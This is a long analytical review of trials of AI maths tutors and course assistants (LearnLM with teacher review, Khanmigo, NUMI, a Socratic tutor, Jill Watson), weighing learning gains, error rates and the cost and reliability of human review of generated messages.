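The Turkish and Harvard tutors had worked solutions in their prompts, but nobody read their replies before the students did. In May and June 2025, Google and Eedi, a UK company that runs an online mathematics platform for schools, tested LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini model trained further for teaching. LearnLM drafted each message, and a teacher decided what the student would see. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports that the teachers sent about three-quarters of the drafts unchanged and caught very few factual errors.

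### From a wrong answer to a reviewed message

Eedi has a library of more than 60,000 multiple-choice questions, each with one correct answer and three wrong ones. Its question writers link every wrong answer to a common misconception. In one question, students have to find the value of 2r² − 4r when r = −2, which is 16. A student who takes (−2)² to be −4 would get 0, so 0 would make a useful wrong option. The platform can infer a likely misconception from the student's choice alone, much as Cognitive Tutor does with a buggy rule, though some students will have guessed or made a careless mistake.

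In the trial, a wrong answer to the first question in a short unit could start a chat. The platform sent LearnLM the question, the student's answer, notes on the misconception and an explanation of the correct answer, along with the student's year group and predicted score. LearnLM's instructions were to write short questions that would lead students to find their own mistake, without giving the answer. A human tutor then approved, edited or replaced each draft. After the chat, the student tried the question again and the platform marked the result, so LearnLM had to assess only what the student typed in the chat.

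The human tutor checks the drafts and can repair a faulty one as well as block it. The student always gets a reply, so rejecting a good draft by mistake takes some of the tutor's time but doesn't reduce coverage.

### What the students gained

The trial involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five schools, and 17 tutors, all qualified teachers. Ninety-one students received only static hints, which are prewritten messages about the misconception behind each wrong answer. The other 74 had chats, which the platform randomly assigned to either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. Both kinds of chat looked the same on the student's screen. The table gives success rates after each kind of help, adjusted for students' earlier performance.

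| Help after a wrong answer | Same question, second attempt | Any later question in the unit | First question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| Supervised LearnLM | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

Chats had a large advantage on the second attempt, which is not very surprising because a tutor had just led the student towards that answer. The last column is closer to an unaided test because the student has moved on to a new topic, although it covers only one multiple-choice question on the same day. Students who had needed no help in the previous unit got this question right 69.0% of the time.

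On that measure, supervised LearnLM was 5.5 percentage points better than human tutors alone. The 95% credible interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, which means that under the researchers' statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies in that range. Under the same model, there is a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM was better. Its advantage over static hints is clearer, at 10.1 points, with an interval from 4.6 to 15.4.

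The real uncertainty is probably somewhat greater, because the 328 results for LearnLM came from at most 74 students, and the analysis seems to adjust for each student's earlier performance but not for repeated results from the same student. The researchers also counted a chat as a static hint if the student cancelled it before the first message. If impatient students cancelled more often, this would have made the hints look worse than they were.

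The trial compared a teacher with LearnLM's drafts to a teacher without them. *Research Notes*, from Stanford University's education research initiative SCALE, concludes from the trial that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own". That overstates the result, because a teacher approved every message. The drafts also benefited from a second reader, which the human tutors' own messages did not have.

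### Why tutors changed a quarter of the drafts

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. Tutors approved 2,691 (74.4%) without edits and changed or replaced the other 926. Many changes were small, such as deleting an emoji, and half of them altered no more than 59 characters.

Tutors most often changed a draft because of its pacing (44.3% of changed drafts). LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a student had found the answer, which tutors said frustrated students and made them lose interest. In one case, it asked a student to explain why the correct option was right, and the tutor replaced the question with a brief explanation. Another 33.6% of changes made a message clearer or more accurate in context, and 19.5% adjusted its tone.

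Bibi Groot, a behavioural scientist at Eedi who co-led the trial, thinks this questioning may also explain LearnLM's better result on the next topic. According to Eedi's *AI in Education #7*, she suspects that human tutors working alone diagnosed and fixed the misconception quickly, while LearnLM made students examine their own reasoning. If she is right, some of the pacing edits may have kept students happier but led them to learn less. The trial cannot test this, because tutors always made the final decision about what to send.

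### Five factual errors, and how many more there might be

After the trial, tutors identified factual errors in five drafts, or 0.14% of the total, and harmful content in none. But the search for errors covered only the drafts that somebody had changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the apparent reason for each change, two tutors checked the labels, and the researchers then searched the labelled drafts for errors. The paper describes this as an audit of all the drafts, but for the approved ones it reports only how many there were.

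The figure of 0.14% is a minimum because it counts only the five errors that tutors noticed during the trial. Any they missed would have gone to students uncounted. If tutors missed a fraction f of the errors, the expected total would be 5/(1 − f). That would be ten errors (0.28% of drafts) if they missed half, or 50 (1.4%) if they missed nine in ten. Nobody measured f, so the trial data cannot show which is closer to the truth.

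Some of the errors are a concern because a busy tutor could easily miss them. One draft gave the wrong number for a highest common factor, one contained a stray Chinese word, and one asked for three numbers when there were two. The other two misreported the answer options. One gave option C as 0.3 when it was 0.5, and the other gave option D as "certain" when it was "impossible". Messages like these two look sensible until the tutor compares them with the question.

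The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. Tutors changed about 310 drafts, nearly 9% of the total, to improve factual or contextual clarity, but the researchers counted only five as factual errors. The Munich researchers, who found errors in 7% of GPT-4's feedback, used a broader definition and reviewed every message.

Eedi's article also gives the total as over 3,000 conversations, when in fact it was 3,617 messages, or roughly 450 conversations.

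A second reading of the approved drafts could settle much of this. If a careful reviewer read n randomly chosen drafts and found no errors, we could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time. Finding no errors in 300 drafts would put the rate below about 1%, and finding none in all 2,691 would put it below about 0.11%.

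### The comparison with textbooks

In No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work*, the education writer Daisy Christodoulou calls the low error rate extremely impressive but still worrying. She argues that textbooks and intelligent tutoring systems can get close to zero errors, especially by their second edition. A student who exchanged 50 messages with LearnLM in each of five lessons a week would see about 12 errors in a 35-week school year.

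That is much heavier use than in the trial. If LearnLM had handled all the chats there, each student would have received around 14 messages a week and, at the same error rate, seen less than one error a year. But both calculations use the minimum error rate, so errors could be more frequent.

Christodoulou gives no measured error rate for textbooks or rule-based tutors, but her claim is plausible because their errors are easier to find and fix. Thousands of students read the same page, and one correction fixes the mistake for all later readers. A generated error may appear only once, in one student's chat. She points out that when a teacher makes a mistake in class, a few puzzled students usually raise their hands, but schools have no equivalent routine for chatbots.

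The static hints were accurate, but students did worse after reading them than after a chat. These hints are the closest thing in the trial to a textbook, and Christodoulou acknowledges that prepared text often fails to address the student's actual question.

### Checking once, before any student asks

Reviewing generated text in advance combines some of the advantages of constrained and free-form tutors. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024), ChatGPT wrote one worked solution for each of 75 algebra and statistics problems. Six undergraduates checked the answers and working, and on average they rejected 24 solutions (32%). They agreed almost perfectly, as we would expect when answers are verifiable.

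The researchers then compared the approved solutions with hints written by human tutors. The 274 participants were paid adults recruited online. Everyone saw whether their practice answers were right and could ask for the correct answer, but the control group had no other help.

| Help during practice | Test before | Test after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | 55.2% | 57.0% | 1.9 |
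| Human-written hints | 53.5% | 65.1% | 11.6 |
| ChatGPT's solutions | 43.5% | 60.5% | 17.0 |

Students given ChatGPT's solutions gained the most, but they started well behind and still finished below those given human-written hints. More of the ChatGPT group had been given college algebra, the hardest of the four lessons. The difference in gains between the two kinds of help was not statistically significant, but this does not show that they are equivalent.

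By contrast, an earlier pilot with 77 people, reported in *Learning gain differences between ChatGPT and human tutor generated algebra hints* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2023), found significantly larger gains from the human-written hints in both lessons. Starting scores distorted that comparison too. In one lesson, the ChatGPT group averaged 80% before any practice, compared with 51% for the other group, and so had little room to improve. Together, the two experiments suggest that checked solutions can help people learn, but they don't establish which kind of help is better.

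The researchers dropped any problem whose solution failed the check, so participants practised only on problems that ChatGPT could solve. In a real course, someone would have had to write hints for the remaining third.

Checking took only about 38 seconds per solution, or 47 minutes for all 75, and that time stays the same however many students read the solutions. Reviewers can also work without a student waiting. But advance review suits only text that doesn't depend on what the student writes, so it cannot cover a conversation.

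To screen out errors, Pardos and Bhandari also had ChatGPT solve each problem ten times and kept the most common answer. This reduced the error rate to between 0% and 2% in the algebra lessons, but only to 13% in statistics. Choosing the most common answer removes occasional slips, but it cannot correct a mistake the model makes most of the time. A model that reviews its own explanations is likely to have the same weakness.

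*Scaling, Demonstrating and Personalizing* (Worden and Heffernan, 2026) reports randomised trials of generated explanations in middle school mathematics, including comparisons with students who received no support. These comparisons can show that the explanations are useful, but not that they are as good as a teacher's.

### Offering the tutor three suggestions

Tutor CoPilot, from researchers at Stanford, leaves more of the decision to the human tutor. LearnLM supplied a single draft, while Tutor CoPilot offers three possible replies, and the tutor can choose one, edit it or ask for new ones. Stanford SCALE describes a trial from March to May 2024 in which 1,000 elementary school students had chat-based math sessions with tutors, only some of whom had this help.

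Students whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. The gain was up to 9 points for students of lower-rated and less experienced tutors. Tutors with the tool were also 10 points more likely to ask students to explain their thinking, while those without it relied more on general encouragement. This fits Groot's explanation of the LearnLM result.

Offering three messages makes it harder for a tutor to approve one by reflex, because the tutor has to compare them, but it also adds reading. The tutors who gain most from good suggestions may be the least able to recognise a bad one, so their larger teaching gains are not evidence that they are better at catching errors. The mastery results and the changes in teaching style don't measure how often the suggestions were wrong.

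### What review costs, and how closely people read

Having tutors review LearnLM's messages instead of writing their own saves only a modest amount of money. After the trial, the researchers ran a small simulation in which six tutors handled chats and six others played students. Supervised sessions lasted 5.1 minutes on average, compared with 3.9 for sessions without LearnLM, but tutors could manage 3.5 of them at once instead of 2.3. The researchers estimate that a tutor could therefore complete 41 sessions an hour instead of 35, lowering the cost per session from about £1.00 to £0.86.

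Less than half a penny of that 86p pays for LearnLM, and nearly all the rest pays for the tutor's time. Companies therefore have a strong financial incentive to weaken the check, since without it they could run the same sessions for a tiny fraction of the price.

Tutors may also be unable to check drafts thoroughly at this speed. With about eight drafts per session, a tutor handling 41 sessions an hour has roughly 11 seconds to review and edit each draft. At the trial's rate of known errors, the tutor would come across a factual error about once every two hours. Tutors have little reason to keep checking the facts when they could approve every draft unread and nearly always be right about them.

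The tutors in the trial clearly read the drafts, since they changed a quarter of them and caught an error as small as one wrong digit. But a tutor can read carefully for tone and pace without checking each number against the question. Tutors also became more comfortable with AI during the trial, and one said they were disappointed when a session had no suggestions. Their trust may have been justified, but it could also have made them less watchful.

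Eedi could estimate the false acceptance rate directly by inserting known errors into drafts during a simulation and counting how many the tutors approve. This rate is also unknown wherever clinicians approve AI-drafted medical advice.

### Trials with less supervision

Eedi plans to move away from approving every message. Its article describes a future system in which the AI works independently and a human moderator steps in when a conversation is flagged as going off track. Catching errors would then depend mainly on the flagging, which might miss a fluent message with one wrong number in it.

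The follow-up trial with Google DeepMind kept the full review. The registered plan, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), compares static content, human tutors and two versions of the AI tutor, one of which also receives the student's history. Each student stays with one kind of help for the whole trial and takes a standardized test at the end, which should give much better evidence of lasting gains. Eedi's *Launched* reports 1,525 students. Eedi expected results by September 2026, but none appear to have been published by early December.

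Google has also tested Guided Learning, a teaching mode of its Gemini chatbot, in Sierra Leone. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) describes an eight-week trial with 1,763 students at 12 schools. Students use Guided Learning directly, so probably no one approved its messages first. Google Cloud reports that students who used it for at least 12 hours made a gain in mathematics equivalent to moving from the 50th to the 64th percentile, or about 0.36 SD. These students may have been more motivated or attended more regularly, so the average benefit for everyone offered the tutor could be smaller.

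A larger test of Eedi's own tutor is under way in the 2026–27 school year. Goel (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, describes a trial at 28 UK schools with a planned 15,000 students. The AI opens a conversation after a wrong answer, and a human tutor joins if the student asks for help. The plan has no step for a person to approve the AI's messages. The trial will compare students' scores on a standardized test with those of year groups that don't use Eedi, but its listed outcomes don't include the AI's error rate.

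## Khanmigo and NUMI: what generated help adds to practice with known answers

Eedi's tutor and many other AI tutors work with questions whose answers are already known. Ordinary practice software can mark such questions and show a worked solution without an LLM. Three experiments from 2026 provide some evidence of what generated help adds.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor from Khan Academy, a US non-profit that publishes online lessons and exercises. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested NUMI, a practice platform built for the experiment. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) compared an LLM tutor with simpler kinds of feedback. The gains were small or uncertain, and Oreopoulos and Low think the main obstacle is that students rarely use the help.

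### How each tutor gets the right answer

Khan Academy first tried to improve Khanmigo's arithmetic. Its *Why We’re Deeply Invested in Making AI Better at Math Tutoring* describes a version that ran problems through a calculator and had the LLM list the ways a student might have reached an answer before replying. Staff also reviewed a large set of conversations by hand. According to Khan Academy's *Khanmigo Math Computation and Tutoring Updates*, Khanmigo was more accurate when it had the human-written exercise, steps, hints and solution before it calculated or evaluated anything. The developers then changed the software to use this material consistently.

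Khanmigo can also use a separate program to verify mathematics. Khan Academy tested a quick check that determines whether a message needs this verification. Across 1.04 million tutoring conversations, the check cut response time by about 0.3 seconds, and "math accuracy held steady". This suggests that the check did not reduce accuracy, but it doesn't show how accurate Khanmigo's math was.

NUMI's prompts contain the current problem and its solution steps. NUMI also uses an LLM to check each draft reply. One prompt, called the critic, scores the draft for formatting, correctness and helpfulness, and another prompt rewrites drafts that score low.

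Asher and colleagues left less to the LLM. In one of their problems, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard, and one side of length x has a 10-foot gate that needs no fence. The correct equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. A short program checked whether the learner's equation was equivalent to this one and selected the LLM's instructions based on the result. If the equation was wrong, the instructions included that result, the correct equation, an explanation, and a direction to guide the learner with questions.

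Even this design left some judgements to the LLM. One participant began with x + 2y = 500, and the tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate. The participant replied 2x + 2y = 500, which correctly answered the tutor's question, but the program would have counted it as wrong because it isn't the answer to the original problem. The LLM treated the reply as correct and moved on to the gate. Two messages later, the participant had the right equation.

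None of the three papers reports how often the tutor's messages contained errors.

### Khanmigo in remedial classes

Oreopoulos and Low ran their trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. Students who were behind in mathematics were already scheduled for daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, which gave hints and asked questions but withheld answers. The other grades continued their usual remedial work, which in 14 of the schools included other practice software.

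Students in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 SD more per school year on a standardized test. The effect was close to zero in the first year and 0.08 SD in the second. Only the second-year result is statistically significant at the 5% level, and the difference between the years could easily be due to chance.

The August 2026 version of the paper does not yet include scores from Tennessee's state test, the trial's other main outcome. Those scores will be a useful check because Khan Academy used students' results on the first test to choose their exercises, so the practice may have matched that test unusually well.

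The trial cannot isolate Khanmigo's contribution, because no group used Khan Academy without it. Oreopoulos and Low instead compare their estimated gain of 0.0072 SD per hour of practice with estimates from an earlier study of Khan Academy practice without AI. The earlier estimates were 0.0047 SD per hour on average and 0.0086 SD in classrooms that used the practice time most efficiently. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the test results can be explained without Khanmigo.

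That is correct, but it doesn't show that Khanmigo added nothing. Given its margin of error, the new estimate could be anywhere from just below zero to about 0.015 SD per hour, so the results are also compatible with Khanmigo doubling the value of an hour's practice.

Among students who had Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills each week made larger gains. The number of chats made no difference once the analysis accounted for skills mastered. This is weak evidence against the tutor, because struggling students may chat more, and if a chat helps a student master a skill, accounting for mastery hides that benefit.

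### How students used Khanmigo

The clearest finding is that students rarely used the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low matched messages with exercise records for 563 students in the second year. Of these students, 96% sent Khanmigo at least one message. But the median student sent a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, even though clicking a suggested prompt counted as a message.

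| What students sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Short answers to Khanmigo's questions, without explanation | 39.4% |
| Clicks on suggested prompts | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal replies such as "idk", or requests for the answer | 12.6% |
| Messages unrelated to the exercise | 9.3% |

Oreopoulos and Low point out that Khanmigo's questions often call for a short answer, so these figures don't necessarily mean that students were avoiding thought when they did reply. Still, only about one message in seven contained the reasoning or questioning that makes a conversation more useful than a list of hints.

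In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, prefers a more favourable figure from the trial, a gain of 0.14 SD for a full year of participation. He also stresses that most of the comparison classes used competing software, so the trial measured the benefit over the alternatives a district would actually have. That point is fair, and it makes even a small effect more valuable at about $15 per student per year.

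Khan describes the 0.14 SD figure as the gain among students who stayed in the remedial sessions throughout the second year. The researchers calculated it by dividing the average second-year effect, 0.084 SD, by the average share of the year that students spent in the sessions, 61%. They did not compare those students directly because students leave the sessions when their scores improve, which would have made the comparison unfair. The calculation assumes that students got no benefit from the programme in the terms after they left the sessions. If they did, 0.14 SD is too high. The figure also covers the whole programme, including the exercises.

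Khan agrees that students rarely used Khanmigo and says this was partly because the interface waited for them to ask. Khan Academy has now built the tutor into the practice itself, and all its school district partners are due to use the new version in 2026–27. In *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan argues that a tutor that can see the current problem can show students where they might go wrong instead of giving them the answer.

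The trial gives one reason to doubt that making the tutor more prominent will be enough. On January 29, 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically soon after the page loaded, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students sent messages. The full redesign goes further, but students who ignore an open chat window may also ignore a tutor that starts the conversation.

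### The same platform with and without AI

The NUMI experiment took place in the same school district as the Khanmigo trial and made the comparison that trial lacked. In March 2026, nearly 7,000 middle school students spent one class period on the platform. They all had instructional videos, practice questions, immediate marking and worked solutions, and about half, chosen at random, also had an AI tutor.

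Oreopoulos and colleagues also randomly assigned about half the students to a mastery rule, which required them to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. They expected this rule to make the tutor more useful, because students have little reason to study a mistake if they can skip to the next topic instead of having to solve the next question alone.

After a wrong answer, NUMI's tutor automatically named a likely misconception and walked the student through the solution, with a question at each step. Students could also press a button for help with the first step of a problem. Students with both the tutor and the mastery rule went through an average of 2.3 walkthroughs, and 42% of them typed at least one substantive message about the mathematics.

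The table shows what happened after a mistake in the first exercise, for students under the mastery rule.

| After a mistake | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Next answer was correct | 31.7% | 40.2% |
| Attempts until the next correct answer | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Minutes until the next correct answer | 5.3 | 8.2 |

The tutor therefore helped students recover in fewer attempts, but each recovery took longer. Students with AI completed about seven questions in the first exercise, while those without it completed about ten. Students with AI were also less likely to answer three questions in a row correctly after their first mistake (57% vs. 62%), perhaps because the class ended before they could.

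These comparisons are weaker evidence than random assignment usually provides. Students with AI made fewer mistakes to begin with, so the students who did make one may differ between the groups. Some of the improvement also came from the first-step hints rather than the walkthroughs. After a mistake on the second question, students with AI were 9.4 percentage points more likely to get the third right. The study's most cautious adjustment for the hints reduces this to 5.9 points.

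### Three points a week later

About a week after the practice session, 6,327 of the students took a four-question test without the tutor. Two questions covered the topic each student had practised, and two covered a topic that only other students had practised.

The most encouraging result came from students under the mastery rule. On the practised question from the first exercise, 40.2% of those with AI answered correctly, compared with 37.0% of those without. The difference, about 0.07 SD, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .065). The two groups scored almost the same on the matching unpractised question (34.1% and 33.9%), which suggests that the students with AI were not simply better at mathematics.

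The AI tutor's three-point gain is small, but so was the gain from the lesson itself: students under the mastery rule without AI scored only about three points higher on the practised question than on the unpractised one. If the AI effect is real, the tutor roughly doubled the benefit of a single class period.

However, the result depends on the mastery rule. Without the rule, students with AI scored slightly lower on the practised questions than students without AI, though this difference could be chance. Averaged over both versions of the platform, AI made almost no difference to practised scores. Among students without AI, the mastery rule raised the share who got three correct answers in a row from 30% to 58%, but they did no better a week later. A short run of correct answers seems to be poor evidence of lasting learning.

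Oreopoulos and colleagues also report a larger AI benefit, of 5.9 points, on topics they classify as more difficult. But students without AI scored higher on those topics (44%) than on the supposedly easier ones (30%), so it is doubtful that the tutor helped most with hard material.

### Explaining a mistake or making the learner fix it

Asher and colleagues examined what kind of help is worth generating. They recruited 400 US adults online who had failed to write an equation for a simple fencing problem. The participants practised on three similar problems and took a test immediately afterwards.

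Participants were randomly assigned to four groups that received different feedback, though everyone saw the correct equation at some point. The first group saw only the correct equation. The second also read an explanation that Gemini had written in advance. The third read the same explanation, plus a few sentences that Gemini wrote about the participant's own mistake. The fourth had a Socratic tutor, which asked questions to lead participants to correct the equation themselves and revealed the answer only after six unsuccessful replies.

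The table shows scores on the three test questions closest to the practice problems.

| Feedback | Test score | Time spent practising |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 41% | 6.8 minutes |
| Prewritten explanation | 48% | 6.8 minutes |
| Prewritten and personalised explanation | 42% | 7.3 minutes |
| Socratic tutor | 54% | 13.3 minutes |

Participants with the Socratic tutor made 206 errors and corrected 131 of them (64%) during the conversation. They scored 0.24 SD higher than the two explanation groups combined (p = .048). They also found the session more interesting and less frustrating, although it took almost twice as long. Asher and colleagues had predicted that the tutor would not improve learning, so the result is unlikely to reflect their expectations.

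This result is still fragile. The comparison combines both explanation groups, and the personalised group did unexpectedly badly. Against prewritten explanations alone, the Socratic tutor's lead is six points, which is not statistically significant with about 100 people in each group. The tutor also had no advantage on the two other test questions, one about a fence with a missing side and one that combined several features. Asher and colleagues acknowledge that participants in the other groups might have caught up if they had spent the extra six minutes on more problems.

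They also found that people who corrected more of their errors with the tutor did better on the test. This fits their view that learners benefit from turning a failure into a success, but people who learn quickly would both correct more errors and score higher anyway.

The personalised explanations had no detectable benefit over prewritten text, which is more surprising because tailoring feedback to each student is one of the main attractions of an LLM. The margin of error runs from about 0.44 SD worse to 0.12 SD better, so any improvement is likely to be small. Participants in this group read both explanations, so the second may have been redundant. Similarly, the old LISP tutor's explanations helped students fix errors sooner but didn't raise their exam scores.

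### Is engagement now the limit?

Oreopoulos and Low conclude that engagement, not access to the tutor, limited what students gained from Khanmigo. Simple arithmetic supports this. If help after every mistake would add 0.24 SD, as the Socratic tutor did in the online experiment, and the benefit is proportional to use, then help after 17% of mistakes would add only about 0.04 SD. The Tennessee trial could not have detected an effect that small, so its test scores might have been much the same whether or not the tutor's help was any good.

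But more use would not necessarily produce much more learning. NUMI's tutor stepped in automatically and students responded to it, yet the best result was a gain of about three points on one question. Oreopoulos and Low also cite a trial of an AI literacy platform in US elementary schools, where encouragement from human tutors increased use without raising achievement.

The personalised explanations also weaken the argument, because they appeared after every error without anyone having to ask and still didn't help. With the Socratic tutor, participants had to produce the next answer themselves. The benefit therefore probably depends on how much of the correction students work out, which a count of messages measures badly. The Turkish trial of GPT-4 is consistent with this, since students there sent plenty of messages to the open chat and used many of them to get answers.

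Students' time may limit tutoring as much as their willingness does. NUMI's tutor added about three minutes to each recovery, and the Socratic tutor nearly doubled the length of the session. In a 50-minute class, a student who works carefully through one mistake has less time for the next topic. An effective tutor would have to choose which mistakes are worth discussing.

The evidence that correctness no longer matters is much weaker. All three tutors had the right answers, so the experiments show that right answers are not enough to produce large gains. They cannot show how errors affect learning, because nobody varied or measured the error rate. Poor replies could also partly explain the low engagement, since a student who gets a wrong or unhelpful response has less reason to ask again.

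More engagement would also expose students to more of Khanmigo's errors. The most common message to Khanmigo was a short answer to one of its own questions, and the stored solution may not cover that exchange. If the redesign succeeds and students talk to Khanmigo after half their mistakes instead of a sixth, they will see about three times as many errors, assuming its error rate stays the same.

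Asher and colleagues published every conversation, so it is fairly easy to find out how common such errors are. They spent about one cent per message and 12 cents per participant, which implies roughly 1,200 tutor messages in total. If a careful reader found no errors in them, we could be 95% confident that the error rate for this tutor and these problems was below about 0.25%.

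## Course assistants and legal research tools: answering from retrieved documents

Khanmigo and NUMI have a stored solution for every exercise. Course assistants and legal research tools have no stored answer when a student asks whether a project can be late or a lawyer asks whether a court has overturned a rule, but some document probably contains one. A popular remedy is retrieval, in which the software fetches passages from a chosen set of documents and gives them to an LLM to answer from. Legal publishers have advertised this as a way to avoid false statements. It seems to reduce them, but in an independent test in 2024, even the best legal tools gave a false or wrongly sourced answer to about one question in six.

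### One question about a syllabus

Before students ask any questions, the software splits the syllabus into short passages and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. AutoTutor compared sentences in a similar way, though newer methods also take account of word order. When a student asks, "Can I hand in Project 2 two days late?", the software converts the question too and finds the passages with the closest embeddings. It puts them in the LLM's prompt with the question and an instruction to answer only from them. The LLM then writes a reply and usually cites the page it used.

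The syllabus for this course might say that late work loses 10% a day, but make an exception in the next paragraph for projects, which the instructor accepts late only by prior agreement. A student with a late project therefore needs to ask first. The assistant could get this wrong in at least three ways.

| What goes wrong | What the LLM receives | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| The search misses the exception | Late work loses 10% a day | Yes, but you will lose 20% |
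| The passage does not contain the answer | Project 2 is due on October 5 | Yes, with a small penalty |
| The reply departs from the passage | The instructor accepts late projects only by prior agreement | Yes, if you email the instructor when you submit it |

The missed exception is the hardest to notice, because a student who clicks on the citation will find that it supports the answer. When the search returns only the due date, the LLM should reply that it doesn't have the answer, but it may instead fill the gap with a policy that was common in its training text. In the last case, the LLM changed the rule even though the search worked correctly.

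Retrieval limits the text given to the LLM, but the LLM can still output claims that the text doesn't support. A program can check whether two equations are equivalent, but checking whether a passage supports a sentence usually takes a human reader or another LLM.

### How Jill Watson answers and when it declines

Jill Watson is a virtual teaching assistant from Georgia Tech. It began answering questions on class discussion forums in 2016. The older system looked up facts in a database, such as the deadline or submission policy for each assignment, and in a list of frequent questions. Taneja, Maiti and colleagues (2024), in *Jill Watson*, describe a new version that uses ChatGPT to answer from the syllabus, slides, notes and textbooks. It handles a question in five steps:

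1. ChatGPT rewrites the question so that it makes sense on its own. For example, "When is it due?" becomes "When is Assignment 2 due?"
2. ChatGPT sorts the question by type. If it has nothing to do with the course, the student gets a fixed message asking for a different question.
3. For a question about the course, the software finds the 20 closest passages and gives ChatGPT the first five. ChatGPT must answer only from these and cite the document and page, or say that it doesn't know.
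4. If ChatGPT finds no answer, the software tries the next five passages, and so on until it has used all 20.
5. A separate prompt asks ChatGPT whether the passages imply the reply. If they don't, the software adds a warning that confidence is low and encourages the student to check.

To make the search less likely to miss something, the software overlaps each passage with the next by half, so a rule and its exception are less likely to be split between passages. It also stores a summary of each passage, because a syllabus may mention an exam on one line and its date on another.

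The last step warns students when the retrieved passages don't support an answer, but it never blocks the answer. This preserves coverage, but students have to deal with unsupported answers themselves. The same model writes and checks the reply, so it may misread a passage in the same way twice. Taneja, Maiti and colleagues chose the checking prompt that caught the most unsupported answers, but they don't report its rates of false acceptance and false rejection. The check also can't detect an exception that the search missed, because it uses only the passages that the search found. The first version that students used had neither the warnings nor the citations.

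### Jill Watson's accuracy

To test the system, four students wrote 150 questions from the materials for an artificial intelligence course, including some whose answers were not in the materials. Human reviewers marked the replies from the old and new versions of Jill Watson and from OpenAI's Assistants service, which also retrieved passages from uploaded files. The table shows numbers of questions, calculated from the published percentages. The same answer can appear in both of the last two columns.

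| System | Correct | Wrong or confusing | Potentially harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Jill Watson | 39 | 67 | Not reported |
| OpenAI Assistants | 47 | 75 | 17 |
| New Jill Watson | 115 | 22 | 2 |

The new Jill Watson and OpenAI's service both used GPT-3.5, so the large difference between them must come from the software around the model. Reviewers suspected poor retrieval in 20 of the new Jill Watson's 35 failures. At least 11 of the 35 were neither confusing nor harmful, and many of these were probably refusals to answer questions that the materials covered.

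The 2025 Georgia Tech article *Georgia Tech's Jill Watson Outperforms ChatGPT in Real Classrooms* reports that Jill Watson's accuracy on synthetic test questions ranged from 75% to 97%, depending on the course material. The headline is misleading, because the comparison with OpenAI's service used prepared questions instead of classroom conversations. The developers also ran the comparison themselves, on one course and against a product that is now out of date.

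In a classroom experiment, the university randomly assigned students in a large online course to sections with or without Jill Watson. All students could use ChatGPT. With Jill Watson, 66% of students got an A and 3% a C, compared with 62% and 7% without it. Ashok Goel, who leads the project, calls the link with grades a correlation in *The Return of Jill Watson* (2024), which is appropriately cautious for such small differences. The developers report on the *Jill Watson* project page that the assistant slightly improved students' ratings of how well the course was designed and organised.

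### Is a generated answer better than the passage?

An assistant could retrieve the relevant page and show it to the student without writing an answer. *Impact of Multimodal and Conversational AI on Learning Outcomes and Experience* (Taneja, Singh and Goel, 2026) tested this alternative with 124 adults who had majored in biology. Participants watched a video on meiosis, a type of cell division, and then spent 15 to 25 minutes studying the topic in an online textbook. One group had a search tool that highlighted relevant passages and pictures. The other two groups had a chatbot that answered from the textbook with citations, one in text alone and the other in text and images.

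| Study tool | Score out of 10 afterwards |
|---|---|
| Search tool | 6.77 |
| Text-only chatbot | 6.55 |
| Chatbot with text and images | 7.24 |

Only the difference between the two chatbots, about 0.6 SD, was statistically significant. Participants found the text-only chatbot more engaging and easier to use than the search tool but showed no sign of learning more from it. Images were an advantage on this test because seven of the ten questions were visual.

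The chatbot with images became the new Jill Watson in a Georgia Tech course in autumn 2025. *AI ALOE Newsletter Spring 26* (2026), from AI-ALOE, the research institute behind the project, lists Jill Watson among the tools now in use at Georgia Tech, Georgia State University and the state's technical colleges. There seem to be no newer figures for its accuracy with real students.

### The University of Maryland trial

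The University of Maryland tested a similar assistant across many subjects. Barshay (2026) reports that the provost asked for a study before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students (*Same researcher, opposite results*). The trial ran in autumn 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors, according to Liu, Sweet and colleagues (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*).

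The assistant used GPT-4o and retrieved passages from materials that each instructor selected on the course website. It answered directly by default, but instructors could set it to guide students towards an answer instead. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose which of them would add the assistant.

In comparisons between sections of the same course, students with access had final grades 0.37 SD lower than students without it. Across all courses, their grades were an estimated 0.29 SD lower, but this difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Participation in online activities such as quizzes, discussions and assignments fell by 0.90 SD in the same-course comparison, and by a similar amount overall. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend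 college.

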